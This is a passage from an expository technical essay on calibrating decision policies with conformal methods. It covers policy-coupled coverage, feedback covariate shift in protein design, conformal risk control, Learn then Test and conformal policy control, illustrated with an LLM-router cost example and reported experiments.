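- Universal coverage: whatever policy the developer uses, the bound of the called model holds on 95% of tasks.
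- Policy-coupled coverage: the bound of the called model holds on 95% of tasks when the router follows the bounds themselves.

Suppose that half of the tasks are bug fixes and half are new features, and that two models have these (invented) bounds:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 12 cents, holds 100% of the time | 8 cents, holds 90% of the time |
| New feature | 8 cents, holds 90% of the time | 12 cents, holds 100% of the time |

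Each model's bounds hold on 95% of all tasks, so both have per-action coverage. But a router that picks the lowest bound calls model B for bug fixes and model A for new features, and the bounds it picks hold only 90% of the time. A router that made the opposite choices would have 100% coverage. Per-action coverage is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which case applies.

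Universal coverage protects even the policy that picks the least reliable bound on every task, which is more than the developer needs. If a model's bound is 50 cents and its calls cost 80 cents, the error does no harm as long as the router always finds another model with a smaller bound. Policy-coupled coverage permits such errors, but Zheng and Jin prove that it still justifies the best-worst-case rule. If the developer knows only that the sets have this coverage, no other policy has a better worst case.

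They also prove that the best achievable average promise is the same under universal and policy-coupled coverage. The proof starts with the best sets that have policy-coupled coverage. On each task, it replaces the set of any action that is less reliable than the chosen one with the set of all possible outcomes. This can only make the replaced action look worse, so the policy and its promises stay the same. Every action is now at least as reliable as the chosen one. The developer can therefore aim for whichever guarantee is more convenient without giving up a better average promise. Zheng and Jin use universal coverage to derive the ideal sets and policy-coupled coverage to build sets from data.

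### Fixing the policy before calibrating

Calibration for the chosen action has the same circularity as before, because a change to the sets can change the choice. Zheng and Jin break the circle by fixing the choice first. Their method uses a log of past cases, each with its features, the action taken and the outcome, and splits it into three parts:

1. Fit. On one part, train a model that predicts the range of outcomes for each action, and hence the utility that each action can promise with a given probability.
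2. Fix the policy. On another part, choose how much coverage to give each kind of case, so that the estimated coverage averages 95%. In each case, the policy takes the action with the highest promise at that level. The estimates may be wrong, so this step guarantees nothing by itself.
3. Calibrate. On the last part, keep only the cases in which the old policy took the action that the new one would take. Lower the promises until enough of these cases meet them.

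The fitted model may rate a different action highest at the final coverage level, but the method keeps the fixed action. It assigns that action the best bound that any action could have at that level, and the calibration checks that the fixed action meets this bound. No other action has a better bound, so the final sets still recommend the fixed action.

A simplified version for the router would choose the model with the lowest provisional bound, then raise every model's bound by the same amount until the chosen bounds hold often enough. If the small model's bound has to rise from 7 to 15 cents, the medium model's rises from 14 to 22, so the small model still has the lowest bound. In the earlier example with ten equally costly models, the extra amount would be 1.13, which raises the margin from 2.33 to the 3.46 needed when calibrating on the router's own choices.

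The matching cases aren't a fair sample of new ones, because the old policy influenced which cases match. Suppose the log contains 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The old router sent 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones to the small model, and the new router would send every task to it. The matching cases are then 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. Zheng and Jin correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which the model-free refugee estimates also use. Each easy task counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times and each hard one 1 / 0.2 = 5 times, so each group has a total weight of 100.

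The method looks for promises that satisfy

(weight of the matching cases that keep the promise) / (weight of all matching cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α.

Adding the new case only to the denominator treats it as a miss and serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the split conformal rank. Zheng and Jin prove that the resulting sets have policy-coupled coverage of at least 1 − α.

The formula also shows how much data the method needs. For a 5% miss rate, the total weight of the matching cases must be at least 19 times the weight of the new case. On average, that total equals the number of calibration cases, including those that don't match. The developer therefore needs about 19/p calibration cases, where p is the probability that the old policy took the required action on cases like the new one. That is 57 cases if the old router chose at random among three models, 190 if it chose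 among ten, and 1,900 if it took the action only 1% of the time.

### Simulated decisions and marketing emails

Zheng and Jin tested the method in a simulation with three actions, four possible outcomes and 30,000 cases, repeated 20 times at miss rates from 2% to 20%. They compared it with RAC, which does not use the logged actions and predicts a single outcome for each case, and with a method that makes separate predictions for each action but does not calibrate them.

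The new method's coverage was close to the target throughout. RAC's coverage was slightly too low because RAC learns from the old policy's mix of actions, and the recommended actions lead to a different mix of outcomes. The uncalibrated method also missed the target, even though its model was trained on more data. These results held for both a correctly specified regression model and random forests. The simulation estimated the old policy's probabilities from the data instead of using the true ones, so the new method's coverage stayed close to the target despite some error in the weights.

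The other experiment uses a real marketing trial with 64,000 customers, which sent an email to a random two thirds of them and recorded who then visited the website. Zheng and Jin assigned these utilities:

| Action | No visit | Visit |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.90 |

RAC again ignores the action, but here its sets covered the outcome more often than stated at every miss rate. One possible reason is that two thirds of the customers in its data had received an email. If emails make visits more likely, RAC overestimates how often the customers it does not email will visit, and it includes "visit" in their sets more often than necessary. Ignoring the action can therefore make coverage too high or too low, depending on how the old and new policies differ.

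The new method stayed close to the stated coverage and had higher average promises than RAC. At low miss rates, this was mainly because it more often ruled out a visit from a customer who got no email, which raises the promise from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher miss rates, it emailed more customers. In both experiments, "higher utility" means higher average promises. Zheng and Jin don't report the utility the policies actually achieved.

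Policy-coupled coverage is an average over all the actions taken, so it can hold even when the prediction sets for one action are usually wrong. For customers whom the policy chose to email, the set essentially always contained only "visit", so it was right only if the customer visited. If a policy emails 10% of customers and 30% of them visit, those sets add only 7 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but they are wrong 70% of the time and would badly mislead a company that read each "visit" as a reliable prediction.

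Action-conditional coverage would prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues provide it only for outcomes that don't depend on the action. Neither method gives the developer a bound that holds separately for each model's calls when the router follows the bounds. The developer could fix the router first and then calibrate each model's bound on its matching calls. But the bounds would then rise by different amounts, and the model the router chose might no longer have the lowest bound.

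### What the guarantee costs

Both methods assume a finite list of actions. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing a continuous action, such as a dose, into steps, which preserves the guarantee for those steps. Requiring a finite list does not limit a router that chooses among a few models, but it can seriously limit a robot or a language model.

Splitting the data is a larger burden for small users. Zheng and Jin use only 20% of their cases for calibration. If the developer logs 500 tasks in a month, the same split leaves 100 for calibration, which is enough for three models chosen at random but too few for ten. Running every model on the same calibration tasks would remove the need for the weights, since every task would then have a matching call, but the developer would have to pay for all the calls.

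Inverse probability weighting also requires the old policy to have chosen actions partly at random, with known probabilities. This is easy to arrange for a router that records its own random choices, and harder for decisions made by doctors or managers. The developer can estimate unknown probabilities, but errors in the estimates affect the coverage.

The best-worst-case rule may also work poorly for a router if the developer cares about solved tasks as well as cost. In the earlier table, the three models had a 55%, 70% and 85% chance of solving the task. A set that must contain the true result 95% of the time has to include failure for all three. If a failed task is equally bad whichever model attempted it, the rule picks the model with the lowest cost bound, regardless of each model's chance of solving the task.

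Finally, the calibration applies to one fixed policy. If the developer retrains the predictor, adds a model or changes the utilities, different logged calls match the new choices, and the developer has to calibrate again. Calibrating twenty candidate policies on the same calls and keeping the one with the best bounds would be another selection, this time among policies.

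## Calibrating the choice of the policy itself

Suppose the developer has trained twenty new routers and has a log of calls from the old one. The developer reweights the log to estimate how often each new router would go over budget, and plans to use the boldest router whose estimate is within the 5% limit. Suppose also that all twenty really go over budget on 10% of tasks, and that each estimate is as noisy as a count over 100 independent tasks. Each router then has a 6% chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one looks safe, in which case the developer would use a router that goes over budget twice as often as the limit allows.

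Estimates from the same log have correlated errors, so the real chance would probably be lower, but the bias is in the same direction. Work on this problem began with protein design, where a model picks the next case to test.

### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, describe an engineer who wants a protein that fluoresces more brightly than any she has measured. She trains a model on the measured proteins and uses it to propose a new one. The new protein depends on the old data, because different measurements would have led to a different model and proposal. Only the relationship between a protein's sequence and its brightness stays the same. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift ("covariate" means feature).

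The ordinary ranking argument fails here because some proteins are more likely than others to be the new one. To correct for this, each protein gets a weight, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the design procedure proposes that protein than the original sampling did. The conformal threshold then comes from the weighted residuals.

The weights are hard to compute because the design procedure depends on the data. To weight an old protein correctly, the method uses the probability that the engineer would have proposed it if it had been the new one. Computing this requires retraining the model with the new protein in place of the old one, using a guess for the new protein's unknown brightness. For each possible brightness, the method computes all the weights and keeps the value if the new protein's residual is at or below the weighted threshold. The resulting set of brightness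 values has the stated coverage for any prediction model, provided that the original sampling could have produced every protein the design procedure might propose.

In general this requires a new model for every combination of protein and guess. For some simple models, such as ridge regression, one model per protein is enough, because each prediction changes linearly with the guess. If there is plenty of data, the engineer can instead train on one part of it and calibrate on another. The design procedure is then fixed before calibration, so one set of likelihood ratios is enough.

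Protein designers can often calculate such weights instead of estimating them, as most users must, because they choose the design procedure and know the random process that generated the training sequences. But a proposed protein that is very unlike the training sequences can have a weight so large that the bound is infinite and therefore useless. With 99 calibration proteins whose weights average 1, a 95% bound is finite only if the new protein's weight is at most 99/19, or about 5.2.

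Fannjiang and colleagues experimented with 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness. Their design procedure picks a variant with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0 every variant is equally likely, while at λ = 6 a variant is about 20 times as likely as one whose predicted brightness is 0.5 lower. They recommend comparing the prediction sets at different values of λ to find a good compromise between high predictions and low uncertainty.

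However, the guarantee holds for a value of λ that the engineer fixes in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that sets with valid coverage for a fixed policy lose their guarantee when someone uses them to choose the policy. The choice then depends on the calibration outcomes, and the weights do not account for this dependence. Including it in the weights would be circular, because the weights depend on the policy, the policy depends on the sets, and the sets depend on the weights.

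*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), by Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, has this circular problem. Bayesian optimization searches for the best design by testing a few candidates at a time, using a statistical model to suggest the next ones. Their method keeps the search in regions where the conformal sets are narrow enough. According to Prinster and colleagues, who include Stanton, it had to find a policy whose own choices produced the coverage it relied on. It also handled only misses, not other losses, and did not fully correct for the dependence that builds up over several rounds.

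*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), an earlier paper by Prinster and others, extends the weights to several rounds, in which each new design may depend on everything observed so far. The weight of a case becomes the total probability of all the orders in which the data could have arisen with that case last. Twenty cases have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so computing exact weights is usually impractical. The sets also still describe a policy that was chosen separately.

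### Conformal risk control

Choosing a policy safely requires a method that calibrates the choice itself. The starting point is *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which generalizes conformal prediction from misses to any loss between 0 and a maximum B. The user has a setting λ, where higher values are more cautious, and wants the risk, meaning the average loss on new cases, to be at most α. The method takes the smallest λ for which

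(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The extra B treats the new case as the worst possible, as He and colleagues did when they chose a cost penalty for their coding agent. Split conformal prediction is the special case where λ is the margin and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the formula allows four misses, so the margin is the 95th smallest residual.

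The proof compares this choice with the one that the user would make if they knew the new case's loss. That ideal choice treats all n + 1 cases alike, so it keeps the risk at or below α. In practice, the user assumes the worst possible loss for the new case, so the actual choice is at least as cautious. If extra caution never raises a loss, the actual choice has no more risk than the ideal one.

That last step fails for many useful losses. Suppose a language model's answer contains four claims, and the user deletes every claim with a confidence score below a threshold. Only the claim with the highest score is false. Raising the threshold deletes the true claims first, so the false share of the answer rises from 25% to 33%, 50% and then 100% before the last claim is deleted. For losses that can rise like this, *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the method's risk can be arbitrarily close to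 the maximum B, whatever α the user chooses.

One fix is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The new losses never rise as caution increases, so the guarantee holds again, but the fix can be very conservative. In the example, the answer would count as 100% false at every threshold that keeps any claim.

Prinster and colleagues apply the same idea to the average loss instead of each separate loss. Their method, generalized conformal risk control, starts at the most cautious setting and tries progressively less cautious ones until the average, including the extra B, first exceeds α. It then uses the last setting before that one. An unusually bad answer now affects the choice only through its share of the average.

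The search order alone doesn't remove the selection bias. Prinster and colleagues prove this with three cases, shown here with a maximum loss of 30 cents and a limit of 20 cents:

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Bold | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Two cases serve as calibration data and the third is new. A setting passes if the average of the two calibration losses and the maximum loss, 30 cents, is at most 20 cents, so the two calibration losses may total at most 30 cents. If case 1 is new, every setting passes and the search selects bold. It stops at medium if case 2 is new and at cautious if case 3 is new. Each of these choices costs 30 cents, the maximum, on the new case.

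In this example, exchanging one calibration case moves the chosen setting λ by a whole step, and the losses change sharply between steps. Prinster and colleagues therefore add two conditions. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of λ, and exchanging one case moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average, the risk is at most α + Kε.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) independently reached a similar result. Angelopoulos measures how much the average loss on a case rises when the user chooses the setting without that case instead of with it. Subtracting this rise from α in advance restores the guarantee. The ordinary method needs no subtraction when the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. For arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, he proves a general upper limit on the amount to subtract, which is about 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases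 and 101 settings.

The required correction can be much smaller in practice. Angelopoulos tested an image classifier that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, with a target of 90% accuracy on the images it answers. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the 1,000 calibration images gave an estimated correction of 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. In a task that marks tumors in medical images, the estimate was only 0.007 points. These estimates are unproven, and Angelopoulos leaves their validity as an open question.

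*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a third option, a correction that covers every setting on a grid at once. This correction is typically larger than one based on stability, but it requires no assumption about how stable the choice is.

### A guarantee for each calibration set

*Learn then Test* (2021) also handles losses that rise and fall. The method tests each setting for evidence that its risk is at most α, correcting for the number of tests, and the user may pick any setting that passes. Its guarantee is stronger, because the chosen setting's true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

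The guarantee of conformal risk control, like that of marginal coverage, holds only on average over calibration sets. With Learn then Test at δ = 10%, the risk exceeds the limit for at most one calibration set in ten.

This protection requires a larger margin. With 1,000 cases, 20 settings, δ = 10% and the simplest test (Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction), a setting's measured risk must be at least 5.1 percentage points below the limit. The extra case in conformal risk control adds at most 0.1 points. Sharper tests narrow the gap, but Learn then Test was still more conservative in Angelopoulos's experiments and in those of Prinster and colleagues. A developer who will calibrate once and use the result for a year may well prefer Learn then Test.

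### Capping the likelihood ratio

Both kinds of risk control rely on a setting that changes the loss, such as a threshold for deleting claims, but often no such setting exists. For example, an engineer can't change whether a proposed protein can be made, only how often the policy proposes it. Conformal policy control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, therefore uses a setting that changes the policy instead.

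It starts with two policies. The safe policy has a risk of at most α and has produced a log of actions and losses. The developer has trained the new policy for higher reward, and its risk is unknown. For each action a in situation x, the method takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x)).

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. When β is very small, the second term is smaller for every action, so rescaling gives the safe policy. When β is very large, the cap has no effect, so the result is the new policy.

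Suppose the safe router randomly sends 90% of tasks to the small model and 10% to the large one, and the new router sends 20% to the small model and 80% to the large one. At β = 1, the small model keeps its 20% and the cap cuts the large model from 80% to 10%. After rescaling, the small model gets two thirds of the tasks and the large one gets one third.

Pessimism and penalties on policy change also keep a policy close to what the data cover, but the strength of the penalty does not directly correspond to a failure rate. Users usually find a good value by trial and error, which uses data and adds another selection step. Here the user chooses α and the calibration determines β.

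### From cautious to bold

Suppose the safe router's log has 1,000 calls. The small model went over budget on 18 of its 900 calls, and the large model on 20 of its 100. The developer accepts overruns on 10% of tasks, and the loss is 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, so B = 1.

For each β, starting with the smallest, the method does the following:

1. Work out the capped policy and weight each logged call by the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the safe one. At β = 1, each call to the large model counts 33.3 / 10 = 3.33 times, and each call to the small model counts 66.7 / 90 = 0.74 times.
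2. Add an allowance for the new task, whose action is still unknown. It counts as an overrun with the largest weight that any action could have, here 3.33.
3. Divide the total weight of the overruns by the total weight of all the calls and the new task. At β = 1 this is (18 × 0.74 + 20 × 3.33 + 3.33) / (1,000 + 3.33) = 8.3%.
4. If the result is at most 10%, try the next β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

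| β | Tasks sent to the large model | Reweighted overrun rate | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe router) | 10% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 33% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 9.7% | 10.1% |

The search stops at β = 1.5, which would have passed without the allowance, so the developer uses β = 1. The allowance grows as the policy becomes bolder, because the least familiar action gets more weight.

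In this example the estimates rise steadily, but with many actions they can go up and down. A developer who looked at all the estimates and took the boldest policy under 10% would favor policies whose estimates fell below the limit by luck. The search stops at the first failure, so it never reaches a later dip.

The router can choose a model by rejection sampling. It draws a model from the new router's probabilities, accepts it with probability min(1, β × π_safe / π_new), and otherwise draws again. At β = 1 it always accepts the small model and accepts the large one 12.5% of the time, so it needs 3.3 draws per task on average. When β is below 1, drawing from the safe policy with a different acceptance rule is more efficient. A draw takes almost no compute for a router, but when the actions are texts, each rejected draw wastes a text that the language model has generated. The method can still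 choose an action without summing the probabilities of all possible texts.

The developer could also fix the cost bounds on other data and count a loss whenever a call costs more than its bound. Controlling the risk then limits how often the chosen models exceed their bounds, which is close to policy-coupled coverage. Zheng and Jin achieve that coverage by keeping the policy and raising the bounds, whereas conformal policy control keeps the bounds and moves the policy back toward the safe one. The method requires both policies to give every action some probability, so a router that always takes the lowest bound first needs some added randomness. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing in a little of the safe policy.

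### What the guarantee promises

Under the theorem's assumptions, the policy's risk is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures the stability of the search. Take the calibration cases together with the new case, and compare the β chosen with one case left out and the β chosen with a different case left out. The difference, divided by the smaller of the two values, is the relative change, and ε is its average when the case left out is the one that turned out to be new.

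In the router example, ε is about 1% if the developer searches a very fine grid of β values. The guarantee is therefore 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 11%. With less data, the choice of β is less stable and the extra term is larger.

The theorem requires only the policy to change smoothly, and the cap ensures that it does. Unlike generalized conformal risk control, it doesn't require the losses to change smoothly, which would be an assumption about the world. With the cap, doubling β changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of two. In the table, increasing β from 0.5 to 1 raises the large model's share from 20% to 33% and lowers the small model's from 80% to 67%.

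The theorem limits risk to α plus a term that the developer doesn't know, which is somewhat weaker than Prinster and colleagues' description of the method as provably enforcing the user's risk tolerance. For generalized conformal risk control, they show how to lower α in advance to cover the extra term when K is known, and they say that a similar result would hold for policy control. The search in their main algorithm uses α without this adjustment.

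### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The first of the paper's three main experiments tests generalized conformal risk control without choosing a policy. It uses 4,851 medical questions with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model split each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. The method set a confidence threshold for keeping claims so that the average share of false claims among those kept stayed below a target between 0.5% and 10%.

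Over 25 random splits, the method met every target. It also kept at least as many true claims as either Learn then Test or the repair that adjusts each loss separately, and often many more. The comparison with Learn then Test is uneven because Learn then Test gives a stronger guarantee. The theorem also gives little support for the result, because the share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score. The result is therefore good empirical evidence for the method on exchangeable data with labels from a language model.

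The second experiment tests conformal policy control on active learning, in which a model chooses the records whose outcomes it will learn next. The three datasets cover robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. The policy was more likely to choose records with uncertain predictions, and Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to be infeasible, so that the policy would tend to choose infeasible ones. With α = 0.2, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while prediction errors fell. On some datasets, the final errors were lower than without control.

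This test is demanding in that each run began with only 48 records, about ten of them for calibration. With equal weights, one infeasible record among ten gives (1 + 1) / 11 = 18%, which passes, and two give 27%, which fails even for the safe policy. In that case the method uses the safe policy anyway, although the theorem assumes this never happens. With so few calibration records, the extra term in the guarantee could also be large, so the observed control is better than the theory can explain. On the other hand, Prinster and colleagues designed the constraint themselves and placed the safe policy's starting data where most records were feasible.

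In the third experiment, a small language model proposes sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Certain neighboring pairs of symbols make a sequence infeasible. Prinster and colleagues trained the safe policy on about 100,000 sequences from a genetic algorithm, then improved it over 20 rounds with DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control limited this share according to the chosen α, and the sequences still improved.

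With α above 0.6, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. This result is encouraging for design problems, where an infeasible proposal only wastes a test. We can infer little from it about settings where failures do harm, because nobody would accept a 60% failure rate there. Prinster and colleagues chose DPO because earlier work had found that it produces many infeasible sequences, so the 80% figure isn't typical of every training method.

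Another experiment tests conformal policy control on an artificial problem with two variables and a 40% limit on constraint violations. A standard form of constrained Bayesian optimization far exceeded the limit at all three settings tried. Adding conformal policy control kept violations well below 40%, with similar or better reward.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The experiments with several rounds don't use the theorem's exact weights, because calculating them requires going through every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat past actions as independent draws from a mixture of all the earlier policies. This ignores that later policies depended on earlier outcomes. In the router example, all calls come from one fixed policy, so the simple weights are exact.

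The allowance for the new case should use the largest possible weight. When there are too many actions to check them all, the method uses the largest weight in a sample, which may be well below the true maximum. The allowance is then too small, and the search may go too far. The method also has to estimate the factor that rescales the capped policy. These errors seemed tolerable in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

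The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration sets, so the risk can be much higher on some kinds of task than on others, as with marginal coverage. The theorem covers only an α that the developer chose beforehand, although Prinster and colleagues present it as an advantage that the same two policies can serve for any α without retraining.

The safe policy must have acceptable risk. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a mild requirement, since any existing policy that meets it will do, but a developer still needs evidence that a policy meets it. To be 95% confident that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 independent cases without a failure. The safe policy must also sometimes take the actions that make the new policy better. If it almost never calls the large model, those few calls get very large weights, and the search stops early.

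Finally, the method assumes the policy is the only thing that changes. The developer knows how each router distributes its calls, and the log records what those calls cost in the past. If the tasks become harder or a provider's model starts writing longer responses, the logged losses are out of date and the developer has to recalibrate. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts.
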